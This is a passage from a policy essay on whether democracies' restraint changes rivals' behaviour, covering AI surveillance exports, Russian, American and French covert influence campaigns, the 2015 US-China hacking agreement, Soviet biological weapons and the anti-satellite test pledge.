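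Both governments had other reasons for these purchasing rules. China had promoted "indigenous innovation" since 2006, and Western sanctions made Russia wary of relying on foreign suppliers. The NSA's conduct may have brought the rules forward by a year or two. Any such effect came from its use of American equipment, since China would have had much less reason to distrust Cisco if the agency had only collected phone records in the United States. The companies that had helped build China's surveillance network then had to compete with Chinese firms favoured by the state, some of which were already selling surveillance systems abroad.

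### Who sells AI surveillance?

In 2019 Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published an index that found at least 75 governments using AI surveillance such as facial recognition, "smart city" sensor networks and data-driven policing. Chinese companies supplied 63 of them and American companies 32, according to Digital Watch's *At least 75 countries use AI surveillance technology, report finds*. By his 2022 update the total had reached 97, including 52 that V-Dem classified as democracies. The index counts countries that have the technology and doesn't measure how much they use it or on whom. Feldstein notes that the technology often produced disappointing results. Lahore in Pakistan installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed flat over the next several years.

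Four economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, studied the sales themselves. They started with the sources behind Feldstein's index, then searched company websites and news reports for every firm they could identify in the business. This gave them 1,636 deals involving facial recognition and similar AI between 2008 and 2021, with people checking each one. China made 250 of the deals and the United States 215. To find out whether a country sold especially to repressive governments, they compared its AI exports with its exports of other advanced technologies, such as robots:

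$$\text{trade}_{js} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_j + \beta_2 S_s + \beta_3 A_j S_s + \gamma X_j + u_{js}$$

Here $\text{trade}_{js}$ is 1 if the exporter sold technology $s$ to country $j$ and 0 otherwise. $A_j$ is 1 if the buyer is an autocracy or a weak democracy, $S_s$ is 1 if the technology is surveillance AI, $X_j$ covers factors such as the buyer's wealth and distance, and $u_{js}$ is the error term. The key coefficient, $\beta_3$, measures the extra tendency to sell surveillance AI, in particular, to autocracies and weak democracies. It was 0.22, or 22 percentage points, for China and −0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero, for the United States.

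The Chinese estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 2 to 42 points, but a second result supports the same conclusion. Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years when their unrest was one standard deviation higher. Unrest had no such effect on purchases from the United States, or on mature democracies' purchases from China.

American restraint does not explain the pattern, because China already had these customers before American companies began limiting such exports. Of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced limits, beginning with Microsoft in 2018. When Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with only deals from before 2018, they found a similar, somewhat smaller bias in Chinese exports. American exports in that period leaned, if anything, more towards mature democracies than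 they did later.

The average autocracy or weak democracy in the sample made 8.5 deals, of which 2.2 were with Chinese companies, 0.8 were with American ones, and the rest, almost two thirds, were with companies from other countries. Feldstein gives the example of Saudi Arabia, which hired Huawei to build safe cities but bought facial recognition cameras from Japan's NEC and interception technology from Britain's BAE.

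China's advantage grew out of domestic policing. Local police forces bought AI partly to suppress unrest, and the contracts gave companies video and other government data to train their systems on. Companies that won these contracts became more likely to export. At least eight Russian suppliers of SORM surveillance technology also export to countries whose governments have used surveillance against journalists and opponents, according to the security company Recorded Future (2025).

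### The same features in democracies and autocracies

The newest comparison, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), examines six systems in detail. Four are Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras in the United States, British police vans with live facial recognition, an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud, and Lavender, which Israel's army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The other two are China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which collects data on Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and Sfera, the facial recognition system in Moscow's metro. The researchers expected the features that make abuse easier to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found weak oversight and the merging of police and other databases in both.

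The cases still differ greatly in what the state did with the data. The IJOP helps officials decide whom to detain, often using simple rules rather than advanced prediction. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay fares, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests, and they arrested former protesters before public holidays. Amsterdam's program wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often in testing, and the city shut it down after audits. It was the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable repression and left those that prevent it for later work, so their study can't show that the form of government makes no difference.

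The study by Sania and colleagues does offer a clue about where such systems come from. The IJOP, Flock Safety's network and Lavender each followed a security crisis, while Amsterdam wanted to catch welfare fraud and Moscow said it wanted to modernise its metro. The study did not identify another country's surveillance as the reason for building any of the six systems, although it did not set out to look for copying.

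## Who began covert influence online, and did Western operations change what Russia and China did?

Russia and China extended their surveillance mainly because they feared opponents at home. The same fear drives many of their influence operations, which are organised efforts to change opinions abroad, often through false identities. But each side says the other started the influence operations. Moscow blames Western subversion for protests in Russia, and a former Pentagon leader described a secret American campaign against a Chinese vaccine as part of an overdue counteroffensive.

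### Who did it first in the Cold War?

In *What Is Disinformation?*, the introduction to his history *Active Measures*, Thomas Rid dates modern disinformation to the early 1920s. "Active measures" was the Soviet name for covert operations meant to weaken an adversary. Rid writes that American intelligence agencies led the way after the Second World War, and that in 1950s Berlin the CIA was at least as good at disinformation as the Soviets. A review of the book in Russia Matters describes a CIA forgeries factory aimed at East Germany. Another review, *Disinformation and democracy*, reports that a CIA-funded printing house in Berlin produced more than 855,000 items in 1957, including forged pamphlets and a jazz magazine. Officers of the Stasi, the East German secret police, received personalised horoscopes designed to unnerve them.

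Rid argues that the Americans then gave up disinformation almost completely, around the time the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, while the Eastern bloc did more of it. By the mid-1960s the KGB was running 350 to 400 such operations a year, according to The American Scholar's *War by Other Means*.

The reviewer for The American Scholar doubted that the retreat was so complete. A review published by the CIA also found it curious that Rid says little about the Congress for Cultural Freedom, one of the agency's operations to support anti-communist intellectuals. The best count of another kind of meddling gives another reason for doubt. The political scientist Dov Levin counted the times Washington or Moscow tried to help or hinder a candidate or party in another country's national election. *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* (Oxford University Press, 2017) reports 117 cases between 1946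 and 2000, or about one competitive election in nine. Levin told WXXI News (2016) that 36 of them were Soviet or Russian, which leaves 81 American ones. He did not count coups, such as the one the United States backed in Iran in 1953.

Levin and Rid can both be right, because Levin also counts open threats to cut aid and open promises of money. The United States could have stopped forging documents and gone on interfering in elections. The American total may be higher partly because more of the evidence is public. Rid could use the CIA's archives, but Moscow has opened far less of the KGB's. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) extended the data to 2014 and searched the earlier years again for missed cases, which together raised the number of interventions by 37.4 per cent.

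Both governments had therefore practised covert influence for decades before social media existed. A Russian official who says that America did it too is right, but this history cannot explain why Russia began using fake accounts when it did.

### Did Moscow believe the West was behind the protests?

In the 2000s, popular protests known as colour revolutions brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. Large protests began in Moscow in December 2011, after a rigged parliamentary election. Putin said that Hillary Clinton, then the US secretary of state, had given the opposition "a signal", and that foreigners were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it. In May 2014 Russia's defence ministry focused its annual security conference on colour revolutions, according to *Countering Color Revolutions* (Gorenburg, 2014).

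Some Western money did reach Russian civic groups. Hackers published emails showing that Golos, which monitored the election, received foreign funding. Golos had never hidden this, as Giles (2012) points out in *Russia's Public Stance on Cyberspace Issues*. Wilde and Sherman (2023) call the protests organic in *No Water's Edge*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment.

The belief in a Western plot still seems to have been sincere, at least near the top. In February 2011, ten months before the Moscow protests, President Dmitry Medvedev said of the Arab uprisings that "they" had been preparing the same scenario for Russia. In the 1970s the KGB ran at least twenty operations against the exiled writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn in Zurich, an effort that Wilde and Sherman judge largely wasted. An agency that only wanted an excuse for repression at home would hardly have done so much against one novelist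 abroad. The belief was also useful to the leadership, and Wilde and Sherman cite the American diplomat George Kennan, who in 1947 described Soviet leaders as both convinced of foreign plots and dependent on them to justify dictatorship.

Even if Russian officials sincerely believed that the West was waging an information war against them, that belief could have had little to do with Western covert operations. In March 2000 Russia's foreign minister described Western newspaper reports about Boris Yeltsin's corruption as an information war. At a UN disarmament conference in 2008, a Russian defence ministry official suggested that a government commits aggression if it promotes ideas online to subvert another government, even in the name of democratic reform. Ending American covert operations would not have removed the grievance, because it extended to journalism and open support for democracy.

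The timing of Russia's online operations also fits events inside Russia and Ukraine better than anything the Americans did in secret. The belief was old by 2011, but the operations grew after the Moscow protests and again after the uprising that drove Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, from power in February 2014. Wilde and Sherman think Russia interfered in the American elections of 2016 and 2020 as much to discredit the Ukrainian uprising and its supporters in Washington as for reasons concerning the United States itself. The belief probably helped cause the operations by making protests look like enemy action, and it did not require Western covert operations.

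### The first fake accounts and the Internet Research Agency

On the public record, the American military used fake social media accounts abroad before Russia did. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (June 2024) dates the practice to 2010. The Drum's *US admits engaging in social media subversion* (2011) reports that in March 2011 the press found a US Central Command contract for software that would let about 50 operators control up to ten false identities each. Boing Boing's *US military launches Operation Sock Puppet, pays contractor $2.76m* (2011) quotes The Guardian's report that the contract probably belonged to Operation Earnest Voice, a programme that began in Iraq as a weapon against al-Qaeda's supporters online.

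Russia probably started earlier at home. In the late 2000s, while the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was publishing evidence of corruption, the Kremlin paid nominally private operators to drown out him and others. When protests began in December 2011, automated Twitter accounts that someone had set up in advance flooded the protesters' messages. The Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm financed by Yevgeny Prigozhin, was attacking opposition bloggers by 2013 and only later targeted Ukraine, NATO and the United States.

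Russians could have read about the American contract in 2011 and followed its example. But they had already been doing similar work against a domestic enemy unconnected to the American programme. Nobody needed a foreign example to think of pretending to be someone else on an internet forum, either.

The troll farm became much larger than the network the 2011 contract described. American prosecutors alleged in a February 2018 indictment that it employed hundreds of people and had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million by September 2016, though some of that paid for work aimed at Russians. In the United States, it aimed to inflame political divisions and, by 2016, to help Donald Trump. Way and Casey (2018) report that from 2015 Russia began interfering in established Western democracies for the first time since the Cold War, and that the troll farm's fake Facebook accounts may have reached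 126 million people. That figure counts people who may have had a post in their feed, whether or not they read it or changed their minds. Rid thinks that many observers later exaggerated the effects of Russia's 2016 campaign, which he calls poorly executed and "designed to be overestimated".

Reuters found that calls in Washington to fight back with propaganda grew after 2016. US Cyber Command reportedly took the Russian troll farm offline for a time around the 2018 midterm elections. In 2019 Trump authorised the CIA to use false identities on Chinese social media to turn opinion against Xi Jinping's government. That year the defence secretary, Mark Esper, signed a secret order that let commanders run psychological operations against Russia and China without the State Department's consent.

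### French and Russian trolls in the Central African Republic

On 15 December 2020 Facebook announced that it had removed a network linked to "individuals associated with French military" and two linked to Prigozhin's organisation. The French network and one of the Russian ones had spent most of the year arguing with each other in the Central African Republic, where Prigozhin had mining interests and his Wagner mercenaries operated. Facebook did not attribute the French accounts to the French government or to the army as an institution. Graphika and Stanford's *More-Troll Kombat* compares the two networks using data from Facebook.

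| | French network | Russian network |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 84 | 63 |
| Facebook pages | 6 | 29 |
| Facebook groups | 9 | 7 |
| Instagram accounts | 14 | 1 |
| Most followers, any country | 4,759 (Mali) | over 140,000 (southern Africa) |
| Most followers, Central African Republic | 34 | over 50,000 |

The French network started in Mali in May 2018, where it praised French and Malian troops and mocked jihadists. Its first accounts aimed at the Central African Republic appeared in January 2019 and posted about several subjects, including the peacekeeping work of France and the EU. On 30 October 2019, Facebook exposed an earlier set of Prigozhin's African networks. Twenty days later, a French-run YouTube channel called Bangui Square posted its first video, a parody of a Russian in a fur hat paying for a news article. The next day, a fake account set up a group called "Anti fake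 news Centrafrique". From then on, the French accounts aimed at the country posted almost entirely about Russian trolls.

Some of what followed was direct copying. A Prigozhin company had paid for a children's cartoon in which a Russian bear rescues an African lion from hyenas representing France and the United States. The French side responded in December with its own cartoon, whose title echoed the Russian one. The French cartoon showed a drunken Russian manager and a blonde troll who didn't know which country she was writing about.

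The Russian side created more than 40 new accounts and pages between January and March 2020. Graphika and Stanford thought these were meant to replace ones Facebook had removed, so they aren't evidence of a reaction to the French. But over the following months the Russian accounts began responding to the French ones. Each side correctly accused the other of being foreign trolls and ran image searches to show that the other's profile photos were stolen. One Russian operator revealed that he was Russian by posting a screenshot with the time in Cyrillic. At least four French accounts became Facebook friends with at least three Russian ones, for unknown reasons. In May 2020 a Russian account claimed that its French opponent had tried to recruit it as a journalist. Both sides also accused real people of being fakes, and Russian accounts smeared Corbeau News, a local news site that had criticised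 Russia.

The French had been running fake accounts in Mali for over a year, so they didn't learn the technique from Russia. But Russian activity did change whom they attacked and what they posted. The changes came within three weeks of a public event that the French accounts mentioned in their posts, which is stronger evidence of influence than the order of dates alone. Unlike the Russian pages, which campaigned for President Faustin-Archange Touadéra, the French accounts stayed out of the Central African Republic's election.

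The French operation had almost no audience, and no Bangui Square video had more than 151 views. The Russian network had a far larger audience, though it spent about $38,000 on advertising and operators can inflate follower counts. In September 2018, a report by the French foreign and defence ministries' own researchers had already advised governments to leave the work to civil society as far as possible, since exposure of a secret operation would strengthen the people it was meant to weaken.

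### The American accounts and the vaccine campaign

In the summer of 2022 Twitter and Meta, Facebook's owner, removed accounts that had promoted American interests for almost five years. Meta removed 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts, which it traced to the United States. Twitter gave the presumptive origin of its set as the United States and Britain. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, called the accounts the most extensive covert pro-Western operation that outside researchers had yet analysed. Working in Russian, Arabic and other languages, the accounts criticised Russia, China and Iran to audiences in Central Asia and the Middle East. Some posed as independent news outlets, and some used AI-generated faces. Graphika had already exposed such faces in a large operation in December 2019, and the French network had used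 two.

The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19 per cent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data were openly linked to the American military. Two videos from the Central Asian group reached hundreds of thousands of views, though one was about a farmer growing fruit in the desert.

The vaccine campaign became public two years later. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that posed as Filipinos and told readers not to trust Chinese masks, test kits or the Sinovac vaccine. It also found that more than 150 accounts, which X had traced to Central Command and its contractors, told Muslims in the Middle East and Central Asia that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. The campaign ran from spring 2020 to mid-2021, over the objections of at least six senior State Department officials.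 Facebook complained to the new Biden administration, which ordered the military to stop.

The accounts in the Philippines and elsewhere together had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated. Filipinos had other reasons to hesitate, including a scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016. After Reuters published its story, the Philippine health department asked for an investigation, according to The Diplomat's *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US ‘Anti-Vax’ Influence Campaign* (2024).

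The people who ran the campaign said they were responding to China, where officials had suggested in March 2020 that an American soldier might have brought the virus to Wuhan. That claim was false, and Chinese intelligence officers used fake accounts to spread a similar one, according to an American criminal complaint. But the Pentagon was partly doing what it already wanted to do, as Russia had been in Ukraine. General Jonathan Braga, who pressed for the campaign, had wanted more propaganda operations for years, and Esper's order predated the pandemic. China was also winning goodwill by offering its vaccines abroad while the United States kept its own for Americans. "So what was left to us was to throw shade on China's," an officer told Reuters.

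### How did Russia and China react?

Russia and China have reacted to the exposed Western operations mostly with public statements. China Daily's *Deceptive tactics deployed to promote pro-West, anti-China narratives on social media* publicised the 2022 findings. China's foreign ministry told Reuters that it had long accused the United States of manipulating social media. Neither response included a change of policy, and there is no public sign that either country expanded its operations because of the exposures. Both were already running such operations, and Beijing still denies doing so, which means it can't easily cite an American precedent to defend them.

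China had its own reasons to start covert influence online. *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan* (2021), an article in *China Brief*, traces the Communist Party's interest in social media manipulation and its preparations to use it against Taiwan, where Chinese manipulation drew attention after the 2018 local elections. In testimony to a US commission, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) used Chinese-language military writing, which is closer to internal planning than a press statement is. The aims he found included shaping opinion, deterring the United States from joining a war over Taiwan and weakening both countries' will to fight. China would have these aims even if the Pentagon had never run fake accounts.

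Western covert operations therefore probably sped up Russian and Chinese ones very little, if at all. It is easier to show that Russian operations influenced American ones. Russia's interference in 2016 helped persuade American officials to loosen their own rules by 2019, and perhaps led the United States to return to covert propaganda against major powers a few years earlier than it otherwise would have. The United States was already using fake accounts before then, but as far as is known, mostly against extremists.

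### Should a democracy use these methods?

Jessica Brandt (2021), in *How Democracies Can Win an Information Contest Without Undercutting Their Values*, argues that democracies should not spread falsehoods or use fictitious people, even against a rival that does both. A democracy depends on citizens believing that they can find out what is true, and a government caught lying abroad may lose their trust. Autocracies also have the advantage in such a contest, because they can control their own media while using other countries'. She thinks France should have exposed the Russian network publicly and helped African governments and journalists resist it. She also recommends sanctions, action against corrupt money in Western banks, and cyber operations like the one against the troll farm.

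One part of her argument is weaker than it looks. According to HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections*, which describes Levin's later work, surveys show that citizens of countries such as the United States don't mind their own government interfering in foreign elections, even if their country has itself been a target. Fake accounts abroad may therefore cost a government less trust at home than Brandt fears. (The countries on the receiving end can pay more, since Levin also found that interference can increase domestic terrorism there.)

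The usual reply to Brandt is that abstaining lets Russia and China operate unopposed. Braga argued similarly when he urged his superiors to fight back, and the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, warns that people who dismiss Russia's campaigns in Africa are helping Moscow. Russia certainly continued its campaigns. BBC's *Russia in Africa* reports that protesters waved Russian flags in Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and Chad. A BBC Monitoring specialist partly attributes this to pro-Russian operations, but another expert says the operations' impact is almost impossible to estimate.

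But the reply depends on covert Western accounts attracting an audience, and these attracted very little. One group had only 34 members, and tweets averaged half a like. Truthful American accounts that disclosed who ran them drew more followers than the covert ones, which supports Brandt's preference for open messaging. The case for fake accounts would be stronger if there were a known example of one winning an argument with the Russians.

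### The American withdrawal of 2025

In February 2025 the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI task force that investigated foreign influence operations. In April the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation, the successor to its Global Engagement Center. He accused the office of censoring Americans.

These decisions cut the United States' defences against other states' influence operations, but they were not restraint in conducting its own. The offices existed to detect and expose foreign operations, which is much of what Brandt recommends. The United States kept at least some of its ability to run such operations itself. The Pentagon had tightened its rules on psychological operations after the vaccine campaign, restoring the role of American diplomats, but in February 2024 it gave the contractor that had worked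 on that campaign a new $493 million contract for clandestine influence work.

Russia continued its covert influence operations. In June 2025 Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign disinformation, described a covert campaign, some of it AI-generated, aimed at French speakers in Africa, and linked it to African Initiative, a Russian news agency (Sunday Tribune, 2025). This should not be credited to Bondi or Rubio, because Russia was already active in the region before they acted. ECFR's *The bear and the bot farm* reports that Moscow had been taking direct control of Prigozhin's operations since his death in 2023, and that Russian agents were working inside Burkina Faso's intelligence service by the end of that year. In February 2025, before the State Department office closed, allAfrica's *Kremlin Disinformation Campaigns Aim to Discredit French Military in Sahel* cited a count of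 more than 80 Russian campaigns in over 20 African countries.

The closures make it harder to find out whether Russia and China have done more since. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, part of the US Defense Department, produced the count of African campaigns, and much of the evidence on earlier operations came from American agencies, companies and universities. If the number of known operations falls after 2025, that could be because fewer people are looking for them.

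## When a democracy holds back, do rivals hold back too?

The closures of 2025 and the American limits on surveillance and drone sales were not strong tests of whether rivals hold back when a democracy does. But the United States has also promised not to steal foreign companies' secrets, given up biological weapons and stopped destroying satellites in missile tests. After 2001 it broke the ban on torture, which it had long supported, so we can also ask whether rivals follow when a democracy breaks a rule.

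A rival will match a democracy's restraint only if it believes the democracy's promise to hold back and would rather do the same than take advantage of it. The rival's preference matters as much as its belief, though advocates of restraint usually worry about belief. A government that is sure its enemy has given up a weapon may see that as a reason to build one.

### Why promises are hard to believe

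In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how a state with very powerful AI could get rivals to believe its promise of restraint. By restraint they mean not threatening a rival's survival, even with AI that would make this easy. That is much narrower than deciding not to use a tool, since a state could keep the promise and still spy with the AI or sell it. In return, they hope only that China or Russia will not attack the United States out of fear of what it is about to build, and they do not ask either country to give anything up.

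A private assurance is "cheap talk" because a government that means harm can give one as easily as a government that doesn't. A "costly signal" exposes a government to a loss that either reveals what it wants or changes what it will later want to do. "Tying hands" is a costly signal in which the government suffers the loss only if it breaks its word. A public promise can work this way if voters or allies would punish the leader for breaking it.

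Suppose Aland promises not to use a new weapon against Boria. Let $G$ be what Aland would gain by breaking the promise later, and $C$ what it would lose. Boria can safely believe the promise if $C > G$, and tying hands raises $C$. Spending money on a gesture doesn't help. A gesture that costs $S$ leaves Aland with $-S$ if it keeps its word and $G - C - S$ if it doesn't, so the difference is still $G - C$. An Aland that secretly plans to attack will also pay for the gesture, since it has the most to gain from keeping Boria calm.

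Two further problems make $C > G$ hard to achieve. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that $C > G$ must still hold after Aland has become much stronger, when it has more to gain from attacking and less to fear from other states' anger. A financial penalty that looks serious today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made rich. The second is the type shift problem. Aland's government may be sincere now, but elections replace governments and power can change the people who hold it, so Boria needs $C > G$ to hold for the most aggressive government Aland might one day have. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, particularly if the country gained from it.

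They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure what will happen. If Boria would lose 100 by being crushed and 40 by starting a war to prevent it, Boria will wait as long as it thinks the chance of being crushed is below 40 per cent. A weak signal could keep its estimate below that level.

The strongest kind of promise makes the forbidden act impossible, for example by building AI systems that cannot help with an attack. Boria would then have to check that every system it knew about had this limit and that Aland had no secret ones. Proving that something doesn't exist is much harder, and this was already a problem with biological weapons.

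The power shift problem matters less when the stakes are smaller. Stealing a turbine design doesn't let a country dominate the world, so an ordinary penalty can outweigh the gain. The type shift problem remains, and it applies to any rule that one administration can rewrite, including the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The promise required little change from the United States, because Obama's January 2014 order on surveillance had already barred the intelligence agencies from collecting trade secrets to help American companies, and American officials had long said that the agencies didn't do this. Chinese hackers had spent those years stealing from American companies,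 so American restraint had not been enough to stop them.

The best public figures on what followed come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, a company that investigates computer break-ins. It covers 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or working for it, and 182 of the intrusions were into American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) shows that the monthly total fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

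But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye did see a further drop just before Xi's visit to Washington, and suspected that China wanted to avoid embarrassment during the talks. It concluded that the agreement was one event among changes that had been under way for years, and it named three causes:

- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under central control. His campaign against corruption also made it riskier for officers to use state resources for private jobs.
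- FireEye and others had published detailed accounts of Chinese hacking from early 2013, including a report that traced years of theft to a particular army unit.
- In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for commercial hacking, the first such charges against a foreign government's personnel. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on hackers, and by that September American newspapers were reporting that he was preparing to use them against China.

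The indictments came the month before the decline began, but Xi had taken charge of a new committee on internet security that February. So we can't tell from the dates whether American pressure or Chinese reorganisation contributed more to the decline.

FireEye could also see only part of the hacking. It relied mainly on its customers' networks, where hackers who had become better at hiding would have looked like hackers who had stopped. But it had no commercial reason to report a decline. The company cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because its customers' break-ins had become smaller and quicker to clean up, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

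Some of the hacking had moved elsewhere. A researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky told Reuters (2016) that one group had apparently stopped attacking the American energy sector and turned to government targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics. He had also seen new spying on India, Japan and South Korea. Theft from American companies didn't stop completely either. FireEye counted 13 groups that broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. One was collecting files on navigation software, which could have commercial or military uses. The agreement banned only theft for commercial advantage, so outsiders who saw the break-in couldn't easily show that it was a violation.

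The improvement lasted about two years. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and alleged that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. By then the United States had put tariffs on Chinese goods, partly in response to the theft of technology. The tariffs may have weakened the agreement, because a threatened penalty gives a government a reason to comply only until the penalty is imposed. Alternatively, China may have finished reorganising its hackers and put them back to work.

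The agreement probably reduced theft for a while, mostly by giving China a dignified way to avoid sanctions. There is little sign that China was responding to American restraint, which had begun years earlier.

### Nixon and the Soviet biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. The weapons he gave up had worked the year before, when the army tested them in the Pacific on caged animals aboard ships. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists.

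Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who read most of the papers prepared for Nixon, explained one of the main arguments in the PBS interview *Dr. Matthew Meselson*. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. By perfecting a much cheaper way to kill whole populations, it was showing weaker countries how to threaten it. This is the demonstration channel, and it gave Washington a reason to stop regardless of what Moscow did.

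Moscow had been working on biological weapons since 1928, and sometime between 1969 and 1971 it decided instead to build a far larger programme that would use genetic engineering. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), the memoir of Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of the programme's civilian front, Biopreparat, describes more than forty sites, hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. The convention had no inspection system, and the West learned little about the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

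A popular explanation is that Soviet leaders thought Nixon was lying. Zilinskas (2016) collects the evidence in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Former weapons scientists told him and his colleague Milton Leitenberg that they all had to attend KGB briefings claiming that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories, which were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit had been superficial.

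This evidence shows what the KGB told its scientists, but not what the Soviet leaders believed. Some of the scientists thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known from their own sources that the American programme had ended, though they may not have told the officials below them. The government papers that could settle the matter remain secret, and none of the scientists he interviewed had been senior enough to know how the decision was made. Meselson offers several possible explanations, including that the Soviet leaders believed Nixon and went ahead anyway as insurance against weaknesses elsewhere in their forces. He concludes that "we don't know what the Soviet thinking was".

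Zilinskas lists six reasons for the decision, and distrust of Nixon isn't a separate one. It appears only as an argument that scientists used to get money. The most important of these scientists was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind. Colleagues remembered him complaining that nobody in the party leadership would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support" (Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be invented). The armed forces had their own reasons. They lacked confidence in a nuclear war with the United States, and some of the weapons scientists thought the main target was China, which had fought the Soviet Union on their shared border in 1969.

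Yet Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons may have strengthened the case of a group of officials in the Soviet defence ministry. In the late 1960s, they thought these weapons were useless to a country with a growing nuclear arsenal. Zilinskas thinks that General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the Soviet programme, probably answered them by claiming that the Americans had secretly moved the work to universities and private companies. Foreign inspections of those laboratories could have made his claim harder to defend. But Moscow was unlikely to accept inspections, partly because they would have had to include Soviet laboratories too.

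After the United States gave up biological weapons, its intelligence agencies made Smirnov's argument easier. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general working for the Americans, passed Moscow false reports that the United States had kept a secret biological weapons programme. The Soviet leadership expanded its own work in January 1973, at about the time it received the reports. The reports came after the original decision, so they can't have started the new Soviet programme, but they may have helped it grow.

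### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

The destruction of a satellite is hard to hide. On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles fired at satellites from the ground, sea or air. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) quotes the State Department's claim that the promise was "verifiable and attributable by many parties". It reports that 16 destructive tests since the first Soviet one in 1968 had left more than 6,300 pieces of debris. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S.-Led ASAT Test Moratorium Gains Ground* found that 2,763 pieces from China's 2007 test and 1,225 from Russia's 2021 test were still in orbit.

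Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea had joined by early October 2022, according to The National (2022). That December, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same pledge. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. By November 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, according to Secure World Foundation's *SWF Releases Space Industry Statement in Support of International Commitments* (2023).

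Besides the United States, only Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite with a missile. These three are critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, and none of them had joined. The 37 countries that had joined made up 19 per cent of the UN's members, well short of the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a cascade to begin. Many more countries, 155, voted for the resolution, but voting for it didn't commit them to follow it.

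Rivals had good reason to think the United States gave up little by making its promise. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) points out that the United States depends heavily on satellites and so has more to lose from debris than most countries. It had shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite with a modified missile defence interceptor, and it had announced no plans since the Cold War to field a weapon built for the purpose. The wording also left room to develop one, since a missile can be tested without hitting anything. Russia and China would want to blind American forces in a war, so they would have been giving up more by making the same promise. Their own draft treaty would ban weapons placed in space but not missiles fired from the ground.

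In 2022 the United States pledged not to destroy satellites in missile tests. If China destroyed none in the next few years, that would be little evidence that the pledge had influenced it, because China had already gone 15 years without destroying one. Russia would be a better case, since it had destroyed a satellite only five months before the pledge, but before that the Soviet Union and Russia had gone decades without doing so. To find an effect, we would need evidence that either government had planned a test and cancelled it.

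### When the United States broke the rule against torture

If a democracy's restraint encourages other states to hold back, its abuses should make them more likely to commit abuses. After the attacks of September 2001 the CIA captured suspected terrorists, held them in secret prisons and tortured some of them. In 2013 the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal campaign group, counted 54 foreign governments that had reportedly helped, for example by hosting prisons, making arrests or letting CIA aircraft land.

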